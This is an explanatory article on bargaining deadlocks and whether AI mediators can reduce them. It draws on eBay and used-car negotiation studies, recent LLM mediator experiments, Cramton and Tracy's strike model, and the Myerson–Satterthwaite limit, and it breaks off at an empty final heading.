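# Can AI mediators break deadlocks that leave both bargaining parties worse off?

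## What a bargaining deadlock is and what a mediator does

A bargaining deadlock occurs when two parties fail to agree, or are slow to agree, even though an available deal would leave both better off. Strikes are the standard example. A company and a union lose weeks of output and wages, then sign a contract they could have signed before the strike began. Negotiators often turn to a mediator, a third party who can talk to both sides and propose terms but cannot impose them. Researchers are now testing software as mediators, including large language models, the programs that write chatbots' replies.

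Suppose a seller would accept as little as $40 for a used bicycle, and a buyer would pay up to $100 for it. These figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept rather than walk away. A reservation value depends on what the party would do if the talks failed. The seller may have a standing offer of $40 from a dealer, and the buyer may know of a similar bicycle across town for $100. The prices between $40 and $100 form the bargaining range, the set of terms that both parties prefer to no deal. At a price P, the seller gains P − 40 and the buyer gains 100 − P, so their gains always add up to $60. This total gain from agreeing, compared with not agreeing, is the surplus, and the price determines only how the two people share it.

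A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and neither worse off. Going from no deal to a sale at $70 is a Pareto improvement because each side gains $30. Going from no deal to a sale at $45 is also one, even though the seller gains $5 and the buyer $55, so a Pareto improvement is not necessarily fair. Raising an agreed price from $70 to $80 is not a Pareto improvement, because the buyer loses $10.

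If the two people could see each other's reservation values, they would only have to argue about the split, but usually they cannot. The buyer's limit of $100 is private information, which means it affects a party's best deal and the other side cannot check it. The buyer also has a good reason to name a lower figure.

### Three kinds of loss

Suppose the seller insists on $95, the buyer will not go above $50, and the buyer leaves. They lose the whole $60 surplus. To find out how often this happens on eBay, Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, studied 12,012 exchanges of offers over 36 products. For one popular mobile phone, buyer and seller agreed in 27.6% of negotiations, and the economists estimated that the buyer valued the phone more than the seller did in at least 50.8%. So at least 46% of the negotiations that could have ended in a worthwhile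 sale did not (1 − 0.276/0.508). The figure was at least 37% for the median product and ranged from 18% to 54% across products. These estimates depend on assumptions about behaviour, for instance that people who offer more tend to value the item more. If we assume only that people accept and reject offers rationally, the data cannot rule out that every worthwhile sale went through.

Now suppose the two people do settle at $70, but only after three weeks, and each week costs each of them $5 because the seller pays for storage and the buyer pays bus fares. Delay has used up $30 of the $60. In a strike the sums are far larger, and the delay may itself be evidence of what the company can afford. Even on eBay, where bargaining is quick and takes little effort, many people don't settle at once. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020) examined bargaining in over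 25 million eBay listings and found that a third of the interactions ended in immediate agreement, while most ended in disagreement or delayed agreement. These results are a poor guide to what waiting costs, since eBay at the time limited each side to three offers and gave the other side 48 hours to answer each one.

The third loss is easy to overlook because the parties have signed a deal. Suppose the buyer and seller agree on $70 and the buyer will collect the bicycle. Delivery would cost the seller only $5, because the buyer's street is on the seller's way to work, and it would be worth $20 to the buyer, who has no car. If the seller delivers and the price rises to $80, the seller is $5 better off than before and the buyer $10 better off, so the surplus grows from $60 to $75. This is a trade-off across issues, in which each side gives way on what matters less to it in return for what matters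 more. People who sign the poorer deal have not, strictly, deadlocked, and they may have agreed quickly, but they have missed a deal that would leave both better off. Finding such deals is a large part of what mediators try to do.

Disputes with several issues offer more room for such exchanges. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, used a role-play in which a buyer says a seller sent the wrong basketball jersey, and each has posted a bad review of the other. Each side divides 100 points among the things it wants. A language model played the buyer and put 57 points on a refund, 16 on removal of the seller's review, 14 on leaving its own review up and 13 on an apology. The human sellers on average put 39 points on refusing the refund, 30 on removal of the buyer's review, 16 on leaving their own review up and 15 on an apology. If they settle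 on half a refund, with both reviews left up and no apologies, the buyer scores 42.5 and the average seller about 35, counting half a refund as half the points. Both do better if the seller gives a full refund, the buyer takes down its review and nothing else changes. The buyer then scores 57 and the seller 46.

People miss even easier gains when both sides want the same thing on an issue and fail to notice. The seller and the buyer may both prefer to hand over the bicycle on Saturday, but each thinks the other prefers Sunday, so they settle on Sunday. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments on agreements of this kind and found them to be widespread. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had a language model propose a revised deal to pairs who had just negotiated the sale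 of a web domain. The revision, called a post-settlement settlement, replaced the original only if both accepted it. Participants adopted it 87% of the time. Since either could keep the first deal by refusing, most of those first deals had probably left something for both to gain.

### Failed negotiations without a deadlock

A negotiation that ends without a deal is an impasse, whether or not a mutually beneficial deal existed. If the bicycle's buyer would pay no more than $35, no price suits both people, and parting is the right outcome. The Program on Negotiation's *How to Find the ZOPA in Business Negotiations* (ZOPA stands for "zone of possible agreement", another name for the bargaining range) gives a similar example about pay, in which a job candidate will not work for less than $70,000. An employer who can pay up to $75,000 has a $5,000 range in which to reach a deal, while an employer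 who can pay at most $65,000 has none. If both negotiations failed, they would look the same to an outsider.

This makes failure rates hard to interpret. Larsen points out in *The losses from failed negotiations* that much empirical work has avoided the difficulty by assuming that people bargain only when a deal is worth making. His own study of American wholesale used-car auctions, *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (2020), is the best attempt to separate the two cases. In these auctions, the seller and the highest bidder bargain when the top bid falls short of the seller's secret minimum. The bids carry information about what buyers think cars are worth. The auction price serves as the first offer, and the seller's response to it puts limits on what the car is worth to the seller. Larsen used about 265,000 of these negotiations to estimate how often the buyer valued the car more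 than the seller did, and compared that with how often they traded.

About 35% of the negotiations failed. Over half of these failures were deadlocks, in which the buyer valued the car more than the seller did but the two sides did not trade. In the other failures, there was nothing to gain from a sale. Deadlocks occurred in 17% to 24% of all negotiations and eliminated 12% to 23% of the potential gains from trade. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of the worthwhile car sales fell through, compared with at least 37% for the median eBay product. Part of this gap may be because the car traders were professionals and many of the eBay buyers were not, though the two estimates also come from different methods.

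The car figures set a sensible target for a mediator. Resolving every deadlock in that market would have cut the failure rate from 35% to somewhere between 11% and 18%. To get it any lower, a mediator would have to talk people into trades that left one of them worse off than walking away. Larsen estimated how values were distributed across the whole market, so his method does not show which particular talks were deadlocks. A mediator facing one stubborn pair also can't tell whether theirs is a deadlock.

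### Mediators, arbitrators, advisers and agents

The legal difference between a mediator and an arbitrator is the power to impose a settlement. The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a United Nations treaty on settlements reached through mediation, defines the mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution". An arbitrator has that authority. Morris-Sharma explains in a United Nations lecture on the convention that an arbitrator hands down a decision, while in mediation the parties reach the settlement themselves. In the bicycle case, an arbitrator who misjudged the seller's position could order a sale at $35, and the seller would have to comply. If a mediator proposed $35, the seller would refuse. Parties who understand their own interests therefore cannot come out of mediation worse off than if they had walked away, but they can also turn down good proposals.

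Mediation is usually defined as voluntary and private. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, but note that many countries require it before any lawsuit. Parties there must try mediation, but they don't have to settle.

AI can take roles in a negotiation other than mediator, and results about one role do not carry over to another. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* describes how Jared Curhan of MIT and Jonathan Gratch of Vanderbilt University classify these roles by where the AI sits. An AI in front of a party bargains on that party's behalf, one beside a party coaches it, one behind a party supports its team, and one between the parties mediates. Only the mediator works for both sides.

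The roles that serve one side differ mainly in who makes the decisions. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, where each player valued the chips differently. They gave players the same language model in three forms. The Advisor suggested a move and the player decided, the Coach commented on the move the player had in mind, and the Delegate made the move itself. Players liked the Advisor best (44%, against 19% for the Delegate), but only access to the Delegate significantly raised the group's total surplus. The model's proposals were better than the players' own in all three forms, but players changed or ignored them when using the Advisor or the Coach.

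That result is relevant to mediators, although none of the three forms was a mediator. The parties judge a mediator's proposals just as players judged the Advisor's, and either party can reject them. The experiment also found that a Delegate raised the surplus of players without its help by 21.6%, because it made better offers available to everyone. So an AI agent for one side can help the other side, though it has no duty to and normally takes instructions from only one party.

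### What an AI mediator is

An AI mediator is software that suggests terms to the parties, or helps them find terms, but cannot bind them to any. The simplest kind is a formula. Each side reports its reservation value or its priorities, and a program computes a settlement. For reservation values of $40 and $100, a rule proposed by John Nash, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives a price of $70. Early negotiation-support systems also used optimisation and fixed rules, and Zhu and colleagues contrast them with current models that take part in the conversation. Hale and Gratch's mediator reads every message in the chat and decides each time whether to step in. Yang and Nyarko's mediator questions each party separately, in confidence, after the deal.

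A formula relies on the numbers the parties report, so a buyer who reports 60 instead of 100 gets a price of $50. A language model can work from ordinary conversation, calm an angry seller or ask about delivery, but nobody can check its reasoning the way they can check a sum. Both kinds of mediator have a deployer, meaning whoever chooses, pays for or instructs the mediator. The deployer may be a marketplace, an employer, a court or the two parties jointly, and its interests may differ from those of the people bargaining.

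### What to measure

Whether AI mediators can break deadlocks is too vague a question to test. Researchers can instead compare negotiations that have an AI mediator with similar ones that have a human mediator or none, and measure how often they end in impasse, how long they take, and how good the terms are for the parties.

A study can record these outcomes separately. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a paper on AI agents bargaining in supply chains without a mediator, offers four usable measures: the share of talks that end in agreement, the number of rounds they take, the share of the possible surplus that the parties realise, and that same share after a discount for delay. If each extra round shrinks the surplus by a tenth, a bicycle sale agreed in the third round scores 100% on the third measure and 81% on the fourth.

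Hale and Gratch report the impasse rate and the total of both sides' points, counting a walkout as zero. A mediator could raise that total by preventing walkouts or by improving deals that people would have signed anyway, and the total alone does not show which happened. Nearly every impasse in their experiment was a deadlock, because a walkout earned neither side a bonus and so, in money terms, any deal that gave both sides some points was better than leaving. Outside the laboratory, a fall in impasses is good only to the extent that a bargaining range existed.

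The human mediators in Hale and Gratch's experiment were 50 people from an online recruitment site, whom Hale and Gratch call novices. Larsen, Lu and Zhang, in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, found that among employees who mediate used-car negotiations by telephone, high performers were 22% more likely to close a deal than low performers. An AI that beats a novice may therefore still fall short of a good professional. But in the many small disputes where nobody would pay for a professional, the alternative to an AI is usually no mediator at all.

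## Why informed parties still strike: private information

Suppose a company and a union both expect that a strike would last six weeks and end with a 4% raise. If they signed for 4% today, the company would keep six weeks of output and the workers six weeks of pay. If both sides can foresee the settlement, neither has a reason to strike. Economists call this the Hicks paradox, after John Hicks, who analysed strikes in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). Hicks attributed most strikes to faulty negotiation, as the economists Cramton and Tracy recount in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (1992), but in their own explanation strikes can happen even when neither side makes a mistake.

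The firm knows what the workforce is worth to it, and the union can only guess. A firm that could easily pay more has a reason to say it can't, so the union has little reason to believe a firm that really can't. *The Determinants of U.S. Labor Disputes* (Cramton and Tracy, 1994) gives an example from New York City's 1990 talks with its municipal workers. One union leader complained that the previous mayor's administration had forecast a deficit every year and the city had always ended up with a surplus.

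A firm that says it earns too little to pay more is more believable if it endures a long strike. A firm that earns a lot from each day's work will pay a high wage to avoid losing those days, while a firm that earns little would rather lose some of them and pay less afterwards. On the fifth day of a 1984 strike at General Motors Canada, union leaders discussed whether to accept the company's latest offer. One said that a month on strike might be enough to show that the company had nothing more to give, but five days were not.

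### What happens when a contract expires

Cramton and Tracy studied 5,002 American contract negotiations from 1970 to 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers. Of these negotiations, 57% involved a dispute, but only 10% led to a strike and 0.4% to a lockout, in which the employer keeps the workers out. The other 47% led to a holdout, in which the workers stay on the job under the terms of the expired contract while talks continue. The study counted holdouts that lasted more than a day. Counting only those that lasted at least six days lowers the share of negotiations with a dispute to 51%.

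The median strike lasted 27 days and the median holdout 32 days. Some disputes lasted much longer, which raised the means to 43 and 63 days. Half of the strikes began within two days of the contract's expiry, and most of the rest followed a longer holdout.

Until then, economists had almost entirely ignored holdouts, perhaps because production continues. But holdouts also waste some of the surplus. Workers may do only what the old contract requires. Pilots at American Airlines, for instance, lowered the landing gear early and flew at lower altitudes to burn extra fuel while their union was negotiating. Outdated rules also stay in force, as at the *Daily News* in New York, where new presses needed eight operators each but the work rules required thirteen. Customers may leave too, as some did in 1990 when employees of the parcel company UPS warned them of a possible strike.

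### How waiting reveals what a firm can pay

In Cramton and Tracy's model, a firm and a union bargain over a single wage for a contract of fixed length. Both know what the workers would receive during a dispute. Only the firm knows *v*, how much the work done under the new contract is worth to it. The union knows the range in which *v* lies and how likely each value is.

The union first chooses between a strike and a holdout, a choice that holds until the two sides settle, and then names a wage. The firm can accept at once or wait as long as it likes before making its own offer. Firms with different values wait for different lengths of time, so by the time the firm makes its offer, the union can work out *v* from how long the dispute has lasted. The two sides then settle as fully informed bargainers would. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that two equally patient bargainers who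 take turns making offers will split the gain from agreement in half. The settlement wage is therefore what the workers get during the dispute plus half the gain from agreement.

The union's opening demand is the wage that it would agree with a firm of some middling value, *m*. Firms worth *m* or more accept it, and the others refuse and wait. In the simplest case, where whatever the firm pays out during the dispute goes to the workers, a firm worth *v* waits until a fraction 1 − *v*/*m* of the contract has passed. (The fraction gives slightly more weight to earlier days, because money now is worth more than money later.)

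### A worked example

Suppose an hour's work is worth between $10 and $20 to the firm, with every value in between equally likely, and a strike pays both sides nothing. If the union could see *v*, they would settle at half of it without a strike. Since it can't, it has to choose *m*. A higher *m* means a higher wage from the firms that accept, but it also makes every firm that refuses wait longer. The two effects balance when

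(20 − *m*)/10 = (*m*³ − 1000)/(30*m*²).

The left side is the share of firms that accept. The right side adds up (*v*/*m*)² over the firms that refuse, each weighted by its probability. The equation simplifies to *m*³ − 15*m*² = 250, so *m* is about 15.98 (4,080.7 − 3,830.4 = 250.3). The union opens at half of $15.98, or $7.99, and about 60% of firms refuse. The table shows the outcomes for firms of four different values. The gains are averages over all the hours in the contract, including those lost to the strike.

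| Value of an hour's work | Share of contract on strike | Wage | Firm's gain | Union's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 37% | $5.00 | $3.13 | $3.13 |
| $12 | 25% | $6.00 | $4.51 | $4.51 |
| $14 | 12% | $7.00 | $6.13 | $6.13 |
| $18 | 0% | $7.99 | $10.01 | $7.99 |

No firm in this example would do better by behaving like a firm of different worth. A firm worth $14 gains $6.13 an hour, averaged over the contract, by waiting 12% of the contract. It would gain $6.01 by accepting the opening demand. If it waited as long as a $10 firm and then paid $5, it would make $9 an hour on only 63% of the hours, for an average of $5.63. More generally, a firm worth *v* that imitates a firm worth *u* gains (*v* − *u*/2)(*u*/*m*), which is largest when *u* = *v*. A firm that pretends to be poorer than it is loses more from the extra days on strike than it saves in wages.

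The union is acting sensibly too. It could ask for $5, which every firm would accept, but asking for $7.99 gets it $6.43 an hour on average, even after the strikes. The firm gets $7.23 on average, and the remaining $1.34 of the average $15 surplus, about 9%, is lost, even though both sides know a strike is likely.

If the union could inspect the firm's accounts and trust them, it would ask for half of *v*, and both sides would average $7.50. Every firm with *v* below $15.98 would gain from this. Cramton and Tracy explain why those firms still don't open their books by saying that the theory applies only where nobody can verify the information cheaply. Accounts show past profits, but *v* depends on future sales and on what the firm could do without these workers. A mediator who simply asked the firm would be told, as the union is, that *v* is low. Only the firm has private information in this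 example; when both sides do, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem limits what any procedure can recover.

The example greatly exaggerates how uncertain real unions are. Contracts in Cramton and Tracy's data lasted 2.7 years on average. At a 10% interest rate, the $10 firm would hold out for about 11 months on a contract that long, but the median strike lasted 27 days. Cramton and Tracy came close to matching the data by assuming that the firm's value lies within 7% of its average. Their model then gives a dispute rate of 52% and an average dispute length of 32 days, compared with 57% and a median of 37 days in the data.

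Matching the dispute rate is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because with equally likely values the model always puts between half and three-quarters of negotiations in dispute, however much the union knows. It can't produce the 43% that Cramton and Tracy found in utilities unless starting a dispute also has a fixed cost, such as lost customers. Cramton and Tracy (2002), in *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes*, calculate that a fixed cost of about 1% of what the parties are bargaining over would halve the predicted dispute rate. The match on length is better evidence, because the predicted length depends heavily on how uncertain the union is.

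With so little uncertainty, the losses are also much smaller. In a version that Cramton and Tracy fitted to the data in 1994, where a strike cuts production by 25% and a holdout by 4%, disputes destroy only about 0.16% of the value of the work, averaged over all negotiations. A mediator could save at most that much by speeding up American wage deals, not counting harm to customers and any lasting bad feeling. A single strike can still be expensive. Canadian strikes in their 2002 survey lasted 59 days on average, and each cost a typical group of about 1,500 workers about 7.5 million Canadian dollars in pay.

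### When a union strikes and when it holds out

Whether workers choose a strike or a holdout depends mostly on the old wage. In a holdout they keep earning it, and they gain extra bargaining power only from the production they can disrupt. In a strike they give up the old wage but can do much more damage.

In the example, the union expects $6.43 an hour from a strike. Suppose a holdout costs the firm 4% of the value of the work. The union then expects a holdout to bring about 26 cents (4% of $6.43) more than the old wage, so the union does better to strike only if the old wage is below $6.17. At an old wage of $5.50, a holdout would bring in $5.76 on average, so the union strikes. At $6.50, it would bring in $6.76, so the workers hold out and stay on the job.

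In this model, a holdout lasts exactly as long as a strike would have. A holdout costs the firm much less per day, but the wage cut it can win by waiting is smaller by the same proportion. If the old wage is $6.50 and the union opens at $6.82, a $10 firm waits 37% of the contract to get the wage down to $6.70. Both the cost and the benefit of waiting are 4% of what they would be in a strike. The equal durations roughly fit the observed medians of 27 days for strikes and 32 for holdouts. The model also implies that making disputes more expensive doesn't necessarily make them shorter.

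The model implies that economic conditions affect which kind of dispute occurs much more than whether one occurs. Inflation that the old contract failed to cover makes a holdout less attractive. Low unemployment makes a strike more attractive, because strikers can find temporary work. Cramton and Tracy tested this in 1994 on the American negotiations and found support for it, though the pattern was weaker after 1981. They suggest that unions had become more afraid that firms would permanently replace strikers. President Reagan had fired striking air traffic controllers in August of that year.

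### Do longer strikes bring lower wages?

If strikes work as the model describes, longer strikes should end in lower wages. In the example, the wage is $7 after 12% of the contract and $5 after 37%. The economist David Card looked for this pattern in Canadian contracts in a 1990 paper and found no sign of it. A year earlier, Sheena McConnell had found that wages in American contracts fell by about 3% for every 100 days of strike.

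Card's result is only weak evidence against the theory. Even at McConnell's rate, a median strike of 27 days would lower the wage by only 0.8%, which is hard to detect among the other things that affect wages. The predicted direction also depends on which side has private information. If the firm doesn't know how little the workers would accept, the workers prove their determination by staying out, and longer strikes bring higher wages. Wages can also rise during a strike if the firm's position worsens, for example when it runs out of stock to sell.

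Card and McConnell both treated the length of a strike as if outside events had set it. But other factors, such as the union's expectations, could affect both the strike and the wage. Two later studies, one of Spanish contracts by Sergi Jiménez-Martín and one of Canadian contracts by Cramton, Morley Gunderson and Tracy, tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, a method that uses only the variation in strikes that comes from a source separate from such factors. Both studies found no clear relationship before the correction, as Card had, but found that longer strikes brought significantly lower wages after it.

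A more direct test would measure how uncertain the union is. Tracy used the volatility of the firm's share price as a proxy, assuming that investors and union negotiators are unsure about the same things. In American contracts from 1973 to 1977, firms with more volatile shares had more and longer strikes. An increase of one standard deviation in volatility was associated with strikes 8 days longer, compared with an average of 50 days. But Cramton and Tracy found the link between volatility and disputes only up to 1981, and not from 1982 to 1989. In Japan, industries with more industry-specific uncertainty had fewer disputes. The evidence therefore fits the theory best for American firms in the 1970s.

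### Rival explanations

The main rival explanation is politics within the union. In 1948 Arthur Ross argued that union leaders care about their own careers and the union's growth as well as about wages. Orley Ashenfelter and George Johnson turned this into a formal theory in 1969. Leaders may know that the firm can't pay what the members expect. If they recommend a low offer, the members may accuse them of selling out, so they let a strike happen, and the members' expectations fall as it drags on. Hicks had observed in the chapter *The Theory of Industrial Disputes* that strikes are less likely when leaders have more control over their members.

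This theory also predicts that wage demands fall during a strike, so Card's test can't distinguish the two explanations. Cramton and Tracy object that the theory assumes demands fall, when it should derive this from how people bargain. They also point out that private information can explain this kind of strike if the members, rather than the leaders, don't know what the firm can pay. In such a strike, a mediator would achieve little by convincing the leaders in a private meeting if the members remained unconvinced.

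Faulty negotiation, Hicks's own explanation, is harder to test, because almost any strike can look like a mistake afterwards. Some evidence comes from Canada, where every province has at some point required a cooling-off period of 2 to 21 days before a strike. If strikes came mainly from haste or temper, a pause should prevent some of them. Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy found that cooling-off periods had no significant effect on how often strikes happened or how long they lasted. The private-information model predicts this, because a short pause barely changes how attractive a strike is to the union compared with a holdout. But each 10 days of required cooling-off was associated with 4.2% lower wages, and the model predicted no such effect.

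Some theorists have shown that costly disputes can occur even when neither side has private information. Raquel Fernandez and Jacob Glazer, and separately Hans Haller and Steinar Holden, studied unions that decide in each round of bargaining whether to strike. Several outcomes are possible, depending on what the firm expects the union to do next, and some waste part of the surplus. Other theorists attribute disputes to commitments that a party has made and cannot easily back out of.

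Cramton and Tracy acknowledge a weakness in their model, which assumes that the union never lowers its demand while it waits for the firm to reply. If the union could lower its demand every day, a firm that refused today would expect a better offer tomorrow. In models that allow this, and in which the firm's willingness to accept an offer doesn't depend on earlier ones, disputes become vanishingly short as the time between offers shrinks. The economists Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere partly resolved this problem by showing that, if the firm's response can depend on earlier offers, an outcome close to Cramton and Tracy's can occur even when the union is free to revise its demand. So the theory explains long strikes only if something, such as a concern for reputation, stops the union from cutting its demand too quickly.

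### Strikes and holdouts today

Large strikes are much rarer in the United States than they were when Cramton and Tracy's data begin. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Trends in Work Stoppages* lists 381 major stoppages (strikes and lockouts involving at least 1,000 workers) in 1970, 51 in 1989 and 5 in 2009. But late deals became more common between the 1970s and the 1980s. The share of negotiations in Cramton and Tracy's data that led to a strike fell from 13% to 9%, while the share that led to a holdout rose from 39% to 53%.

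Large strikes have become somewhat more common again. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026) counts 30 that began that year, compared with an average of about 18 a year over the past two decades. They involved 306,800 workers and about 1.5 million lost working days. Smaller strikes may have become less common. *In a cooling strike climate, healthcare heated up* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that researchers at Cornell University and the University of Illinois, who track stoppages of all sizes, recorded a fall of nearly 16% in 2025.

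About three-quarters of the workers in the large stoppages of 2025 worked for state or local governments. They lost an average of 3 days each, compared with nearly 11 for workers in private industry. Cramton and Tracy note that their model applies most directly to the private sector, so it may explain little about most of today's strikers. A government has no profits to hide, although a union may still not know how much politicians are willing to spend.

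For example, California's contract with its largest public employees' union, Local 1000 of the Service Employees International Union, expired on 30 June 2026. The workers stayed on the job for 16 weeks, then walked out for one day on 21 October. It was the union's first strike in 44 years, according to Xinhua's *California's largest state-worker union stages first strike* (2026). The union wanted raises totalling 20% over three years, a larger state contribution to health care and more flexible rules on remote work. In a model where a firm shows its limits by enduring a long strike, a one-day strike would reveal almost nothing. It may have served to warn the state or rally members. Labor Notes' *The First-Ever California State Workers' Strike* (2026) describes it as a strike over unfair labour practices, and the union accused the state of bargaining in bad faith.

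The strike almost certainly accounts for most of the latest monthly figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Work Stoppages* page lists one major stoppage beginning in October 2026, involving 95,000 workers. The union gave the same number for employees eligible to strike, so the count may include some who went to work that day. The count leaves out the 16 weeks of holdout before the strike.

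## The limit that no mediator can pass

In the strike example only the firm had a secret, and both sides knew that a deal was worth making. When two people haggle over a used bicycle, both often have secrets, and neither can be sure that a bargaining range exists. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that in this situation no voluntary procedure brings about every worthwhile sale unless an outsider puts in money. Their proof covers haggling, sealed bids and every kind of mediator.

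The theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one object, and it has four main conditions:

- Both sides have private information. Each knows its own reservation value, but knows only how likely the other side's possible values are. The two values are independent, so one gives no clue to the other.
- The possible values overlap. Some sellers would want more than some buyers would pay, so a worthwhile sale is possible but not certain.
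- Taking part is voluntary. Once people know their own value, they stay away from any procedure in which they expect to lose.
- No outsider adds money, so the seller can't receive more than the buyer pays.

The theorem also assumes that people care only about their expected gain in money and will lie to increase it. Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that a sale happens exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

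### Why honesty is expensive

To arrange every sale in which the buyer values the good more than the seller does, a mediator needs honest reports of both values. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, explain the theorem with a scheme that removes the temptation to lie. The buyer pays the value the seller reported, and the seller receives the value the buyer reported. If the seller values the good at $40 and the buyer values it at $100, the buyer pays $40 and the seller receives $100. A buyer who reported less than $100 would pay no less and would risk losing a good purchase, while one who reported more would only add purchases at prices above $100.

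Each side now gains the full $60 surplus, but the sale creates only $60 in total, so the mediator is $60 short. Ausubel and colleagues show that when the possible values overlap, charging both sides a fee to take part never covers the shortfall. The mediator can't tell keen buyers from reluctant ones, so the fee has to be low enough for the buyer who expects to gain least from the sale, and that buyer may expect to gain nothing. Cleverer payment rules don't help either, because any rule that induces honesty and makes every worthwhile sale gives each side the same expected gain as this one, apart from a fixed sum.

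### Why the theorem covers every mediator

Real mediators rarely ask each side for a number and compute a price, but the revelation principle shows that any equilibrium outcome of their methods could also be reached by a simple procedure in which both sides report their values truthfully.

Suppose two people bargain through a mediator, each using the strategy that serves them best given how the other behaves. A machine could replace the mediator by asking each person, in confidence, for their value, working out what someone with that value would have done in the original negotiation, and carrying out the resulting deal. Someone who answers honestly gets the result of their own best strategy, and lying would only get them the result of a strategy they could have used in the original negotiation but had no reason to choose. So both people answer honestly, and the machine produces the same deals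 as the mediator did.

Every mediated negotiation therefore has an equivalent in which people report the truth, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no such procedure produces every worthwhile sale. A more intelligent mediator may find a better procedure, but it can't pass this limit by reasoning harder, because the limit comes from what the two sides have an incentive to reveal. To do better, it would need outside money or evidence about the values that the parties can't fake.

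The limit applies to late deals as well as failed ones. Ausubel and colleagues point out that if both sides discount the future at the same rate, a sale next month is equivalent to a sale today with probability below one. A mediator can turn some failed deals into late ones, but can't eliminate both failure and delay.

### A worked case

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a procedure in which the buyer and the seller each submit a sealed offer. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise they don't trade. Suppose that the item's value to each side is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for $100. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Applications with Incomplete Information* derives the offers by assuming that each side's offer rises in a straight line with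 its value.

Let *b* be the buyer's value and *s* the seller's, and suppose the seller asks *a* + *cs*. If the buyer raises a bid of *p* by a tiny amount *δ*, two things happen. The price rises by *δ*/2 in every sale that would have happened anyway, and the probability of such a sale is (*p* − *a*)/*c*. The buyer also wins some extra sales, with probability *δ*/*c*, and gains *b* − *p* on each. At the best bid the two effects cancel:

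(*b* − *p*)/*c* = (*p* − *a*)/(2*c*), so *p* = 2*b*/3 + *a*/3.

If the buyer bids *d* + *eb*, the same reasoning gives the seller a best asking price of 2*s*/3 + (*d* + *e*)/3. Both slopes are therefore 2/3. The constants must satisfy *d* = *a*/3 and *a* = (*d* + 2/3)/3, which gives *a* = 1/4 and *d* = 1/12. The buyer bids 2*b*/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2*s*/3 + 1/4.

The bid meets or exceeds the asking price only when the buyer's value *b* is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's value *s*. In the bicycle case, a seller with a value of $40 asks $51.67 and a buyer with a value of $100 bids $75, so they trade at $63.33. If the bicycle were worth only $60 to the buyer, the bid would be $48.33 and they would not trade, even though a sale would have created $20 in value.

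Let *g* be the gap *b* − *s*. For positive gaps, its probability density is 1 − *g*. If every worthwhile sale went through, the expected gain would be the integral of *g*(1 − *g*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. With sealed offers, sales happen only when *g* is at least 1/4, so the expected gain is the integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. That is 27/32 of the possible gain, or about 84%. Sealed offers miss 44% of the worthwhile sales, but those are the sales with the smallest gains.

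The failure rate can therefore be high even when the loss is modest. Freyberger and Larsen's eBay estimates count every worthwhile deal that failed, including any that no mediator could have recovered.

### Why no voluntary scheme does better in this case

A buyer will report their value honestly only if doing so gains them at least as much as claiming a lower one. Buyers with high values have more lower values they could claim, so any procedure has to leave them a larger gain. Likewise, it has to leave a larger gain to sellers with low values, who could claim higher ones. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these required gains average out to 1 − *b* per sale for the buyer and *s* for the seller, where *b* and *s* are their values. Together they come to 1 − *g*, but the sale creates a gain of only *g* = *b* − *s*.

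A sale with a gap above 1/2 thus leaves money over, and a sale with a smaller gap uses money up. Without a subsidy the total can't fall below zero, so the gap in completed sales has to average at least 1/2, whatever the procedure. If every worthwhile sale went through, the average would be only 1/3. A mediator does best by starting with the largest gaps and working down until the money runs out. The balance at each gap is 2*g* − 1, and the integral of (2*g* − 1)(1 − *g*) from *g* = 1/4 to 1 is zero, so the money runs out at a gap of 1/4. Sealed offers stop at the same gap, so no unsubsidised voluntary scheme beats them here.

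The table compares four procedures, with values between $0 and $100.

| Procedure | Worthwhile sales made | Possible gains realised | Money per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale | 100% | 100% | $16.67 subsidy |
| Sealed offers (gap of $25 or more) | 56% | 84% | none |
| Fixed price of $50 | 50% | 75% | none |
| Profit-seeking broker (gap of $50 or more) | 25% | 50% | $4.17 profit |

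A mediator that announced a price of $50 and did nothing else would realise three-quarters of the possible gains, only nine percentage points less than the best procedure. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a fixed price can always secure at least half of the possible gains if the median seller's value is below the median buyer's. Myerson and Satterthwaite also analysed a profit-maximising broker through which the two sides had to trade. It would block every sale in which the buyer's value exceeded the seller's by less than $50, and so lose half of the possible gains.

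Even the 84% depends on people walking away from a gain they can see. When the offers are $51.67 and $48.33, both sides can work out that the values are $40 and $60. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that 7 pairs in 32 end up in this position. If these pairs kept haggling, others would learn to expect a second round and make less generous first offers. A mediator cannot forbid a second round, though it could keep the offers secret.

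### Relaxing the conditions

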